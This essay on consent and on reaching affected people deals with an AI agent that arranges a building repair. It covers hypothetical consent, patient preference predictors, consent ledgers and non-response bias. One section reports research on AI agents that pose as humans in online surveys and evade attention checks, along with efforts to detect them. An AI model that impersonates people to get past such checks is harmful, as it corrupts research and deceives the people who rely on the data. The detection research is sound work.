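Hypothetical consent is the permission a person would give if asked. The best-known objection to relying on it comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. John Rawls had defended his principles of justice by arguing that people would agree to them in an imagined fair situation, and Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) applies this to permission. Consent is a power that has its usual effect only when someone uses it, so a person who would have said yes if asked has not given permission.

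Enoch discusses a second objection. Suppose an unconscious patient would agree to a blood transfusion because she wants to live and has a family she loves. Those reasons seem good enough to give her the blood, so the fact that she would have agreed adds nothing.

Enoch answers that the patient could agree for many different reasons, such as a fear of death, a sense of duty or a philosophy paper she wants to finish. The doctor doesn't need to know which. If the treatment is permissible whenever she would have agreed, whatever her reasons, then her hypothetical agreement itself helps justify it. Enoch compares this to explaining something by a substance's solubility in water, which can be a better explanation than the particular physical structure that makes it soluble.

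Enoch compares two unconscious patients to show that hypothetical consent sometimes matters. Both would have refused a transfusion while awake, one because she is a Christian Scientist and the other because he is terrified of needles. Treating the patient who fears needles seems fine once he is unconscious, since he would gladly be rid of his fear. Treating the Christian Scientist still seems troubling, because her religious objection is part of a commitment she identifies with.

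Enoch concludes that actual consent protects nonalienation and sovereignty. Nonalienation means that a person's life fits her deep commitments, and sovereignty means that certain decisions are hers to make. In his example of sovereignty, a daughter keeps the salt from her father for his health. No deep commitment of his is at stake, but how much salt he puts on his dinner is up to him. Hypothetical consent can sometimes replace actual consent for protecting nonalienation, but not for protecting sovereignty.

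This is a partial defence, and Enoch doesn't claim to have a complete test for when hypothetical consent matters, but it is still useful for the repair. Choosing a slot that fits residents' lives is mostly a matter of what they need and care about, which a good inference can largely settle, while who enters a flat is mostly a matter of sovereignty. Enoch mentions the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking. If you took the book because you correctly predicted she would say yes, you would still be treating her badly.

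### Patients, organ donors, gifts and touches

Acting on a prediction is easiest to justify when the patient is unconscious, because nobody can ask her and waiting may kill her. Enoch thinks that sovereignty no longer matters in the same way when she can't make a decision. Once she wakes up, the doctors have to ask her before the next transfusion. If a resident is at work until six, by contrast, the agent can wait for her reply.

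Organ donation is harder, because the person could have answered while alive but often didn't. In *Presumed Consent, Autonomy, and Organ Donation* (2004), Michael Gill defends taking organs unless the person opted out. Suppose that 70 of 100 people who left no instructions wanted to donate. An opt-in system goes against the wishes of those 70, and an opt-out system against those of the other 30. Gill thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, so he prefers the policy that leads to fewer of them. He accepts that it is wrong to interfere with a living person's body without her permission, but thinks our duty to the dead is to follow their wishes.

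Robert Veatch and Jonathan Pitt had already objected in *The Myth of Presumed Consent* (1995) that presuming consent is not the same as having it, and that surveys show many people do not want to donate. Douglas MacKay argues in *Opt-out and Consent* (2015) that Gill fails to show that opt-out policies respect people's autonomy, though other benefits, such as the lives saved, might still justify them without any claim that people consented. Even if Gill is right, his argument gives the agent little help, because it concerns people who can no longer answer. It would not justify a landlord in counting unanswered messages as permission, because his tenants can still answer.

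Asking someone's permission for a surprise gift would spoil the surprise they would have agreed to. The giver usually doesn't need permission, because the recipient can refuse the gift or put it away. Repainting someone's bathroom as a surprise is different, because they can't refuse it once it is done. A sister with a spare key may know from years of visits that she is welcome to let herself in, which is closer to having permission than to predicting it. The landlord's agent has no such history with the resident, who also has no particular wish for a plumber's visit to be a surprise.

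Enoch discusses a case of trivial touching that Dougherty suggested to him. A passenger has fallen asleep on a train, and someone gently touches her at the last stop to wake her. This seems permissible because she would surely have agreed. Enoch suggests that her hypothetical consent may only be evidence, for instance that the touch isn't the kind of thing that needs her permission.

An agent can take similar liberties, such as having the caretaker move a parcel away from a resident's door before the plumber brings in his tools. But an agent that manages many buildings will take them far more often than a helpful neighbour. If it took 10,000 small liberties in a year and 1% of the people affected minded, it would annoy 100 people. The agent should keep to things that neighbours commonly do for one another, and stop when someone objects.

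### What patient preference predictors can justify

Doctors and philosophers have argued for years about similar questions raised by patient preference predictors, which estimate what treatment an incapacitated patient would choose. Apart from how accurate the predictors are, they disagree about whether an accurate prediction would be enough to respect the patient's autonomy.

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed predicting a patient's preferences from survey data about people with similar characteristics. Stephen John and Nathaniel Sharadin objected that this is the wrong kind of evidence. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* describes the strong version of their view, on which a decision for a patient should use only reasons and evidence that she took into account herself, or would have. The paper's example is S, a 26-year-old in a persistent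 vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. Survey data might show that most young women like her would refuse tube feeding, but S may never have thought other women's preferences relevant.

If S's messages suggested that she would want tube feeding, the paper's proposed personalised language model could predict this even though most similar women would refuse. Earp and colleagues hold that following such predictions can respect a patient's former autonomy by tying the decision to the values she held when she could last decide. They note that one recent critic denies that deciding as the patient would have decided gets its moral force from respect for her former autonomy.

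In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that a personalised model often fails to provide the personal justification that distinguishes it from a survey-based predictor. Suppose that, in the training data, people who order Chinese food and watch horror films tend to refuse life support. A model could use this pattern to predict a patient's choice correctly, but the prediction would be based on a correlation among other people rather than her values, just as a survey-based prediction would be. The model might also phrase the prediction in her style, which could make a guess look like her considered view.

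If the patient said something relevant, Marchegiani would show her words to the family and doctors, with the date and context. A model trained on her messages may not distinguish a joke made ten years ago from a serious talk last month. This seems right to me as far as evidence goes, but even with her own words, her family still has to infer what she would have decided unless she was giving instructions for this situation.

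Patients may also care about how others decide for them. Jakob Mainz raised this objection to the survey-based predictor, since a patient might want the treatment it recommends but not want an algorithm to choose it. The personalised model would be designed to predict these preferences too. Its predictions could show that a patient would object to its use, but they can't replace her permission. If she never agreed to let a model choose for her, a prediction that she would have agreed is another case of hypothetical consent.

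Enoch's work raises a further problem about what the model should predict. Suppose a committed Christian Scientist would give in and accept a transfusion if he were awake and facing death. His commitments favour refusing, but his predicted choice is to accept. Enoch isn't sure which the doctors should follow when the man is unconscious, and making the model more accurate wouldn't settle the question.

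Ballantyne and Style, whom Earp and colleagues discuss, make the most useful suggestion for the agent. They would use the model while the patient can still decide, to draft an advance directive for her to correct and approve. This saves her some work and leaves the decision to her. The agent could likewise send the resident a permission form with its best guess at a convenient time filled in, but it should leave the line that gives permission blank.

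These predictors are all meant for people who can't answer. Nobody in this dispute proposes using them instead of asking a competent adult.

### Which effects need permission

Singh suggests that, ideally, anyone whom an action may affect adversely should consent to it. His example is an agent that posts a photo of its user, Alice, with her friends, after making sure that the friends agree. This works well for a photo, but for the water shut-off it would give each of the 40 households a veto. If each household accepted a given slot with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, the chance that all 40 accepted would be 13%. Anyone who might suffer a flood from the old pipes could also veto postponing the repair, so the owner might have no permitted option.

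*Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy* (Apeiron, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2025) has a narrower rule. An agent needs consent if its action requires or affects a resource under another's sovereignty. These resources include a person's body, goods and knowledge, as far as legal and moral rights protect them. A rented home belongs on the list too, because the lease gives the tenant a say over who comes in.

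For the repair, this gives roughly the following division. Law and local custom will change some of the answers.

| What the agent might arrange | What it owes the resident |
|---|---|
| A plumber goes into her flat | Her permission, unless the lease already gives it or there is an emergency |
| The caretaker takes her bicycle out of a locked store | Her permission |
| The hire firm learns that she is on dialysis | Her permission, though the agent can order a supply without giving the reason |
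| The water goes off for six hours | Notice and fair consideration of her needs |
| The plumber drills in the stairwell at noon | Notice and fair consideration of her needs |
| The agent uses her phone number to tell her about the repair | Usually no further permission, if she gave the number for such messages |

Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a legitimate interest can be enough to use someone's phone number, but using their health data requires explicit consent or another specific exception.

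A claim to consideration can still be very strong. The resident on dialysis can't forbid the repair forever, but the owner must not cut off her treatment to save a few hundred, so the agent has to find her another supply or a different time. Her claim comes from how serious her need is, and she would have it even if she had never heard of the repair. The resident who doesn't want the plumber in her bathroom has a much smaller need, but she can refuse without giving a reason.

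The hard cases involve several people who have a say over the same thing. Apeiron and colleagues assume for simplicity that one agent has sovereignty over each resource. That assumption doesn't fit two flatmates who share a bathroom or four friends in a photo. For an ordinary repair, one adult flatmate's consent is probably enough to let a plumber in, but not if the agent knows that the other flatmate objects.

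### Permission in the calculation

The usual value-of-information calculation treats the resident's objection as a cost. If the agent needs her permission, entering without it should not be among its options at all. Let *P*(yes) be the chance that she agrees, *G* the gain over the best act that needs no permission, and *c* the cost of asking:

Value of asking = *P*(yes) × *G* − *c*

If she agrees, the plumber goes through the flat and the owner saves 200. If she refuses, he works from the stairwell and the owner saves nothing. Asking costs 2, so with a 95% chance that she agrees, its expected value is 0.95 × 200 − 2 = 188.

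An agent without the constraint would compare this with entering without asking. Suppose it counts wronging a resident who would have refused as a loss of *D*. Entering is then worth 200 − 0.05*D*, which is more than 188 if *D* is below 240. With a better predictor, it would ask even less often. At 99.9% confidence, it would enter without asking unless *D* was above 2,200.

With the constraint, asking becomes more valuable as the agent grows more confident that the resident will say yes. At 99.9% confidence, asking is worth 197.8, because the agent can't collect the 200 without her consent. The agent can still use its prediction to recognize when asking is pointless. Here it should ask as long as the chance of a yes is above 2/200, or 1%.

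If asking costs more than it would save, the agent should choose an option that doesn't need permission. Suppose the resident is abroad, and waiting for her answer would delay the repair by a week at a cost of 250. Asking is then worth 190 − 250 = −60, so the plumber should use the stairwell. The owner pays 200 more than she would have with the resident's permission, and the agent can't avoid this by deciding that the resident would have agreed.

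How firm the constraint should be is debatable. Many philosophers who believe in such constraints think they are overridden when enough is at stake, as in the case of the burst pipe. But a saving of 200 is not an emergency, and if an agent could call it one whenever asking permission was inconvenient, the constraint would have no effect.

### Evidence that people value being asked

The resident's permission matters because the decision is hers. There is also evidence that people like to have a say, even when it doesn't change the outcome.

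In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley had 179 students work on a task with a target that the experimenter set. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter decided on the target, some only afterwards, and others not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure as fairest, but those who spoke afterwards, when their opinion could no longer affect the target, still rated it fairer than those who never spoke. Feeling in control explained only part of the effect of having a say.

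*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), by Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz, measures how much people value making a decision themselves. Participants could keep control of a risky project or hand it to another person, and they stated the least effort from that person that would make them hand it over. At that level of effort, keeping control and giving it up should have been equally attractive. Participants later valued the gambles from both options as simple lotteries, with no decision attached. On average, they valued the gambles from handing over control about 17% more than those from keeping it, so they had been willing to accept a gamble they valued less to decide for themselves.

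These were laboratory decisions about targets and money, made by people who had signed up to take part. The closest evidence about AI agents comes from Wu and colleagues' study of data permissions, in which participants wanted the assistant to ask again about more than half of their decisions. But that was their own assistant, and questions from a stranger's agent are more likely to be a nuisance.

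If the resident values being asked, the agent can subtract that value from the burden of asking her. A value above 2 would cancel the burden of the interruption. But this value isn't what makes her consent necessary, because her neighbours might also enjoy deciding whether the plumber may enter her bathroom, and their enjoyment wouldn't give them the right to decide.

The result about speaking afterwards is a little worrying, because an owner could have the agent ask for opinions after the plumber was firmly booked, and residents might feel better about a decision they had no part in. High satisfaction scores wouldn't show that they had been left out. If the agent is only collecting comments on a finished plan, it should tell residents so.

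### Keeping permissions separate from predictions

A developer can build the distinction into the agent. *Proactive Service Agents* describes a permission ledger, which is a record of what the agent may do, to what, for what purpose and until when. The ledger is separate from the agent's beliefs. An estimate that the resident is willing belongs with the beliefs, and only a verified event can change the ledger. In symbols:

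κₜ₊₁ = *K*(κₜ, *a*ₜ, *f*ₜᵖᵉʳᵐ)

Here κₜ is the current ledger, *a*ₜ is what the agent has just done, and *f*ₜᵖᵉʳᵐ is the part of people's feedback that the system has verified as giving, changing or withdrawing permission. *K* is the rule that turns these into the next ledger. If the resident let a plumber in last year and has never complained about repairs, the agent may become 99% sure she will agree, but the ledger stays the same until she writes "Yes, Tuesday at ten is fine".

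Apeiron and colleagues specify what such an entry should contain. They represent a consent as ⟨*G*, *R*, *N*, *g*, *t*⟩, where *G* gives the consent, *R* receives it, *N* is the set of rules both agree on, *g* is *R*'s stated goal and *t* is the action. For the repair, the resident allows the owner's plumber to enter her bathroom on Tuesday between ten and eleven, and the owner commits to repairing the joint. The rules can also prohibit actions, such as photographing the flat.

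A change to any of these parts requires new consent. If the plumber wants to replace an old tap he has noticed, or to come on Wednesday instead, the agent has to ask again. The paper's running example of missing consent is Facebook's tag suggestions, which allegedly stored biometric data from people's photos without their agreement. Those people's agreement to use the site would not have supplied the missing consent.

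The model also describes how consent changes over time. Consent starts in negotiation and becomes active if the two sides agree. If they don't, it ends there. Active consent ends when the permission expires before the action happens, somebody withdraws, both sides have kept to the rules, or one of them breaks a rule. The resident doesn't have to repeat her consent every hour, and it still holds while she is asleep. But if she writes at nine on Tuesday that she has changed her mind, the permission ends and the plumber has to use the stairwell.

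Neither source reports a trial in which these designs protected people from a working agent. A ledger can also be falsely reassuring, because it shows that the resident agreed but not whether her consent was valid.

### What makes consent valid

Singh lists conditions for valid consent. The person must communicate it without coercion and have true and complete beliefs about what she is agreeing to. She must be mentally fit to decide, be paying attention, and meet legal criteria such as a minimum age. The other party must not mislead her or hold her in subjection.

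For the repair, the agent should tell the resident who is coming, when, for how long and what he will do to the wall. It should also tell her that he can work from the stairwell instead, because otherwise she may think that refusing means no repair for anyone. Her ten-year-old son can't give permission, even if he answers the phone and sounds certain. An adult who is confused after an operation may have to wait until she feels better before she can decide, and some people can never answer for themselves.

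The usual view is that information matters because ignorance makes a choice less autonomous. Taylor denies this in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*. But even if a resident can choose autonomously without knowing that the plumber will leave a hole in her tiles, an agent that knows about the hole and keeps quiet is misleading her, and that seems a sufficient reason to tell her.

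Most people may also set a lower standard for valid consent than philosophers do. *The Role of Autonomy in Medical Consent* reports studies in which ordinary people counted consent as valid if the person was capable of making an autonomous decision, even when she made this one irrationally or in a way that didn't reflect who she was. On this view, the agent should accept a competent resident's consent even if she gives it for a poor reason. By contrast, Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, thinks that consent is extremely important but often questionable, for instance when people have adapted their preferences to poor options. A tenant may say she doesn't mind people walking in because her previous landlord did so whenever he liked and minding never helped.

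The agent can't undo the tenant's history, but it can avoid adding pressure of its own. Singh points out that people accept whatever terms a website offers because the terms are complicated and not negotiable. A tenant may likewise agree because she needs the landlord to renew her lease. The message should say that refusing won't affect her tenancy, and the landlord has to make sure that this is true. The agent shouldn't ask for a reason or keep asking after she says no.

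Better predictions make this problem worse. *Consent across power differentials*, a forum post, compares it to looking after a child when you already know how she will react to each way of presenting a choice. You could have caused any sign of agreement she gives, even without meaning to. An agent that has learned which messages get a yes is in much the same position. In the formula above, raising the chance of agreement by ten percentage points is worth 20 to the owner, whether the agent offers a more convenient time or makes the resident nervous about saying no.

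So the developer shouldn't reward the agent for getting a yes. The developer could write one neutral message, have someone who doesn't work for the owner check it, and use it for every resident. According to the post, people also need room to change their minds and some form of recourse, since they may later notice things they couldn't have anticipated. The resident should therefore be able to send the plumber away after he arrives, and to reach a person if he won't leave.

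## Finding and reaching the right people

So far, the calculations have mostly been for a case where the agent can ask all 40 households and each one answers. But the owner's list names only the people who signed a lease, and some of them have sublet to people the owner has never heard of. When the agent sends its message, it gets replies from only 20 flats. Before it can rely on those replies, it has to work out whom the repair could affect, find a way to reach them, check who is answering, and decide what to do about the flats that haven't replied.

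### Whom each option affects

Political philosophers face a similar problem with the all-affected principle, the view that everyone a decision affects should have a say in it. Robert Goodin showed in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that the principle is circular if it covers only the people the decision actually affects. Who is affected depends on which option is chosen, and that may depend on who takes part in the decision.

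An agent can make the same circular mistake. If it picks the evening slot first and then asks only the people an evening shut-off would affect, it will hear from parents who bathe their children at seven but not from the resident whose carer washes him at ten in the morning. It then can't tell whether switching to the morning would be better or worse.

Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any possible outcome could affect. But somebody also decides which options to consider, and leaving one out affects people too, so the group keeps growing. Fung and Gray (2024) write in *The All-Affected Principle* that this leads to everyone in the world having a vote, through representatives, on every decision that possibly affects them. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that this is the only coherent reading of the principle, but that it makes the principle useless for drawing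 the boundaries of democratic units, which was its original purpose.

The agent has an easier task because it is looking for information and permissions, not deciding who gets a vote, and its owner has already limited what it may arrange. It can also ignore trivial effects. Fung and Gray mention narrower versions of the principle that count only effects on especially important interests.

According to a summary by 11KBW, a set of barristers' chambers, an English court ruled that a public authority's proposal affects people if it creates a real possibility of a material change, even if the change is unlikely and never happens. A private landlord may not be bound by this test, but it gives the agent a sensible threshold between certain harm and any imaginable effect.

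The agent can then work from the options to the people:

1. List the options still open, including postponing the repair and any temporary measures.
2. For each option, trace what changes, where and when, and list everyone with a real possibility of a material effect.
3. Remove people whose answers could not alter the plan, unless the agent needs their permission or owes them notice.
4. Contact everyone who remains before choosing, and tell them which options are open.
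5. If a reply suggests a new option, repeat the steps for that option.

| Option | People to add to the list |
|---|---|
| Water off from 9 a.m. to 3 p.m. | Residents at home in the day, and visiting carers |
| Water off from 4 p.m. to 10 p.m. | Families with young children, and people who cook at home |
| Postpone for a month | The household below the worst joint |
| Put a water tank in the courtyard | Residents who park there, and neighbours whose gate the lorry would block |

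A list of tenants would have left out the neighbours, who don't live in the building. The owner could also keep the list of people to ask short by refusing to consider certain options. If she never considers postponing the repair, nobody asks the household that would rather have it tomorrow.

### Addressing the flat instead of the leaseholder

Suppose tenants have sublet four of the 40 flats. The agent emails the four people on the lease, who now live elsewhere, and they all reply that either slot is fine. If the agent records these flats as able to manage, and each has the usual 1% chance of medical need, the expected harm is 4 × 1% × 5,000 = 200. These replies are worse than no reply, because they give the agent no reason to follow up.

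The plumber's drawings are a better starting point than the owner's list because they show which flats will lose water. The agent can have the caretaker put a letter through each of those doors, addressed to everyone who lives there. The letter should give a phone number as well as a web page, and be written in the languages the residents read. *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data* recommends recruiting participants in several ways, because each reaches different groups.

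A subtenant who gets the letter may not answer because she fears the landlord will find out she lives there. The agent doesn't need her name to learn whether anyone in the flat needs running water. The owner could promise to use the replies only for the repair, and if the owner intends to keep that promise, the letter should include it.

### Online workers and the kidney exchange

The people a decision affects are sometimes harder to reach than paid survey respondents. In a kidney exchange, for example, patients who have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors. An algorithm looks for the swaps that allow the most transplants, and several sets of swaps often tie. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) wanted to break these ties with people's moral judgments. To try out their method, they questioned online workers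 instead of patients.

Participants in one study of kidney allocation came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. First, 100 workers named traits that a policy for allocating kidneys should or shouldn't consider. They most often favoured considering age, health-related behaviour and general health. Another 289 workers then compared eight fictional patients in all 28 pairs. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily before diagnosis, and either had no other major health problem or had skin cancer in remission.

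Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model to turn the 8,092 choices into a score for each kind of patient. In this model, the probability that a worker picks patient *i* over patient *j* is *p*ᵢ/(*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ), where *p*ᵢ and *p*ⱼ are the patients' scores. The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission scored 0.003.

In simulations of five years of matching, the algorithm matched about 62% of patients with or without the scores. With the scores, it matched patients of the favoured type nearly twice as often as patients of the least favoured type. Nearly all of the difference was among pairs whose blood types make them hard to match, such as pairs with a type O patient. The results barely changed when the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced weights in the same order, so they depended on how the workers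 ranked the patients.

Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using these weights in a real exchange. They want patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff to help set them, and they warn that MTurk workers may not represent the general population. They also say the right mix of people isn't obvious. For example, medical training doesn't seem to help anyone judge how much it should matter that a patient has small children.

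Asking the public how kidneys should be allocated has some merit, because anyone might need one someday and current patients have an interest in rules that favour people like themselves. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) recruited members of the public to learn how lay people think kidneys should be allocated. Earlier studies it cites questioned patients and medical professionals, so it is possible to reach patients.

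But members of the public who have never had kidney disease can't say what another two years on dialysis would be like, though they can say which rule seems fair to them. Similarly, an agent that surveyed tenants in other buildings might learn which slot most people prefer, but it would still be inferring what the residents of this building need.

### Checking who is answering

An answer may also come from a machine. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (PNAS, 2025), Westwood built an AI agent that completes online surveys while posing as a person. It receives an age, income, education and home state, remembers its earlier answers, and makes plausible typing errors. Surveys often include attention checks, such as an instruction to tick a particular box, to catch careless people and simple bots. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 such checks.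 It also typed 17 every time a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi.

Westwood also calculated that between 10 and 52 fake answers would have been enough to change which candidate led in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 American presidential election. The polls had about 1,600 respondents on average.

Westwood showed that such an agent can complete a survey, but he didn't show that many agents do. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing a survey from a link is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a platform that tracks its members over time. They also complain that he withheld his code. PNAS rejected their reply. One of them works for Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, and another used to advise it.

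Prolific also funded *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a preprint that tested for AI agents at 13 survey companies. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the researchers flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 of the companies and about 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. Westwood pointed out that outsiders can't check the result because Prolific hasn't released its detection tool to them.

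A more independent estimate appeared in PNAS in October 2026. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) first tried 12 tests on 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept five that humans rarely failed and AI agents often failed. In person, 2.4% of people failed at least one of the five, compared with 6% of respondents on Prolific, 19.6% on Qualtrics and 41% on MTurk. These numbers may overstate the number of agents, since a person who pasted in text could also fail. Most of the samples also had only about 100 people.

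One AI agent, whose designer knew all the tests, was never caught. It took 22.5 minutes per survey and cost $6.23 to run, while participants earned $1. That cost should deter people who fake surveys for money, but not someone who wants to change the result.

People who use a chatbot to help them answer studies are harder to count. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with their records of 712,930 submissions. ChatGPT had helped with only 1% of the submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of these. The 1% may be too high because all 408 workers used ChatGPT at least weekly, or too low because the data didn't cover other chatbots. In 55% of the assisted submissions, ChatGPT supplied an answer about something personal or subjective, such as an attitude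 or a preference.

Higher figures from single studies don't necessarily contradict this. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot study copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. Copying or pasting doesn't prove AI use, and people are more likely to do it when answering open questions than when giving ratings.

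Many false respondents are people rather than bots. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes an investigation that found people trading MTurk accounts on Facebook and answering from countries where they weren't supposed to be.

Few people would pretend to live in a flat just to answer questions about its plumbing. Paying for replies would make this more tempting, but the agent can limit replies to one per flat by printing a different single-use code on each letter. Westwood thinks surveys that contact people at random addresses are probably immune to the attack he describes, and letters delivered to each flat have the same advantage.

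The code shows that the reply came from someone with the letter, but not that a resident wrote it. The resident may have told her own AI assistant to handle the landlord's messages. If that assistant guesses that she can manage without water, the agent receives another prediction that looks like her answer, and it could have trouble noticing. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) found that detectors did little better than chance when an AI agent completed a whole survey in character. Zhang and colleagues did much better, partly because they could see how respondents typed, which an email doesn't record.

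So the agent should ask directly whether a person in the flat has read the question, and phone the flat if the answer matters and seems doubtful. Westwood says in Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) that the technology to verify real human participation already exists. But stricter checks would discourage some of the people the agent most needs to hear from. If residents had to show identification before asking for water, a subtenant afraid of her landlord would probably say nothing.

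### What silence may hide

Twenty flats have replied and 20 haven't. The agent can supply the flats that say they need water, but it knows nothing new about the others. Non-response bias is error that arises because people who don't answer differ from those who do. For an average or a percentage, it has a simple formula:

Bias = share who didn't answer × (average among those who answered − average among those who didn't)

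On average, 1% of the 40 flats have a medical need. The flats that didn't answer may have the same 1% chance of need as the rest, or they may have a 2% chance while the flats that answered have none. In the second case, an agent relying on the replies would estimate that nobody in the building needs water. The bias would be 0.5 × (0% − 2%) = −1 percentage point, which is as large as the true rate.

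| | Silent flats are like the rest | Silent flats have all the need |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of need in a flat that answered | 1% | 0% |
| Chance of need in a silent flat | 1% | 2% |
| Expected cost of supplying flats that ask | 20 | 0 |
| Expected harm if the silent flats get nothing | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Lowest expected cost | About 1,020 | 1,200, for the building-wide supply |
| Value of asking | About 180 | 0 |
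| After interruption costs of 80 | About 100 | −80 |

Without asking, the agent would hire the building-wide supply for 1,200. If the flats that don't reply are like the rest, 20 replies save about 180. If the silent flats have all the need, the agent still has to hire that supply, and it has bothered 40 households for nothing. If the building's average chance of need stays at 1%, a chance of just over 1.1% in the silent flats is already enough to make asking not worth its burden.

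The plan that costs 1,020 also cuts off water to 20 flats that didn't reply, and there is an 18% chance that at least one of them needs it for medical care. The owner saves 180, but a patient who missed a letter bears the risk. An agent that gives any extra weight to the worst-off household should not choose this plan.

It is hard to predict whether someone who depends on running water because of an illness will reply to a letter. Her need gives her a strong reason to answer, but the illness that causes it may also leave her in hospital, exhausted, or unable to read the letter.

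Professional pollsters usually get replies from far fewer than half the people they contact. The response rate for telephone surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, fell from 36% in 1997 to 6% in 2018. Pew now relies mainly on an online panel that it recruits by post. The panel's response rate has recently been about 3%, counting everyone who declined to join or later dropped out as a non-response.

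A low response rate doesn't always mean a large bias. In *The Impact of Nonresponse Rates on Nonresponse Bias* (2008), Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva compared 59 studies and found that the response rate alone poorly predicted the size of the bias, which varied a great deal between questions in the same survey. Pew found in 2017 that its telephone polls were still accurate on many political and social questions but overstated how many people volunteer, presumably because volunteers are also more willing to answer a pollster.

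Collecting more answers doesn't make a sample representative if the same kinds of people stay silent. In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimated US Vaccine Uptake* (2021), Valerie Bradley and colleagues showed that a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated the share of American adults with a first Covid vaccination by 17 percentage points in spring 2021. An agent that can message thousands of people for almost nothing could easily mistake a large number of replies for a representative sample.

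### Reminders, visits and protective defaults

The easiest way to get more replies is to send a second message. *Methods to Increase Response to Postal and Electronic Questionnaires* (2009), a review of randomised trials by Phil Edwards and colleagues, found that following up on a postal questionnaire multiplied the odds of a response by about 1.35. If 20 of 40 households had already replied, that would mean about three more replies. But the reminder would interrupt 20 households, and the three that answer may well be the ones that had merely been busy.

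Trying a different channel can help more when the person didn't receive the first message or couldn't read it. A phone call may reach someone who doesn't read email, and a neighbour who speaks their language may reach someone who couldn't read a letter. But a fifth message to someone who has seen the first four mainly adds to their burden.

The caretaker can also knock on doors. He may notice an oxygen cylinder in the hall, or learn from a neighbour that flat 31 is empty. A visit takes more time and is more intrusive, especially for someone ill or hiding from the landlord, so it makes sense to send him only to the flats that haven't replied.

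With a protective default, the agent decides in advance what to do for anyone who doesn't reply, choosing the action that guards against the most serious harm. For the shut-off, it would assume that residents who haven't replied need water. For access through the bathroom, it would assume it doesn't have permission, and the plumber would work from the stairwell. Choosing between text and email for updates can't cause serious harm, so the agent can use whichever most people prefer.

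Separate supplies for 20 silent flats would cost 2,000, so at this point the protective choice is the building-wide supply at 1,200. Separate supplies cost less once fewer than 12 flats are silent. Suppose the caretaker visits all 20, at a cost of 10 each including the interruption, and gets an answer at 16. The agent then gives the other four flats a supply without knowing whether they need one.

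| Cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| 20 visits | 200 |
| Supplies for the four flats still silent | 400 |
| Expected supplies for flats that say they need one | At most 40 |
| Total | At most 640 |

This saves at least 560 compared with the building-wide supply, or 480 after subtracting the 80 for the original question. It also no longer matters whether the flats that didn't answer were like those that did, because every flat has either answered or received water. The remaining risk is that someone gave a wrong answer.

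The visits cover their cost only if at least 11 of the 20 households answer the door. If the caretaker has reached only two of the first ten households, the agent should probably stop the visits and hire the building-wide supply.

### People who cannot answer

Some people can't say what they want, but the agent should not assume this too quickly. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005 in England and Wales, nobody may treat an adult as unable to make a decision until all practicable steps to help them make it have failed. Capacity also depends on the decision. A man with dementia who can no longer manage his money may still be able to say that he wants his bath in the morning. Similarly, a six-year-old who is too young to let the plumber in can still say that the drill frightens her.

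When someone can't answer, the agent can ask a proxy respondent, meaning someone who answers on their behalf. A daughter who looks after her father knows facts that no record contains, and she can answer questions nobody foresaw. But relatives often guess wrong about what a patient would choose, and they have interests of their own. The daughter may prefer the evening slot because she works mornings. The agent should therefore first ask her when her father needs water and what happens if he goes without it, and only then ask which slot she thinks he would want.

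An advance directive avoids guesswork because the person wrote down what should happen if she could no longer decide. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From Inferring Preferences to Enabling Choice*, argue that acting on such a deliberate statement respects a patient's autonomy more reliably than even a highly accurate prediction does. They want developers to do more to help people write directives. However, Kuldeep Yadav and colleagues (2017) combined 150 American studies and found that only about 37% of adults had completed one. These directives also cover only medical care.

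People also change in ways that a directive doesn't anticipate. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy, and asks what doctors should do if she had earlier signed a document refusing treatment in that condition. He thinks they should follow the document because it expresses her view of her whole life. Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that doctors should protect Margo as she is now, because she enjoys her days and may no longer care about the values behind the document.

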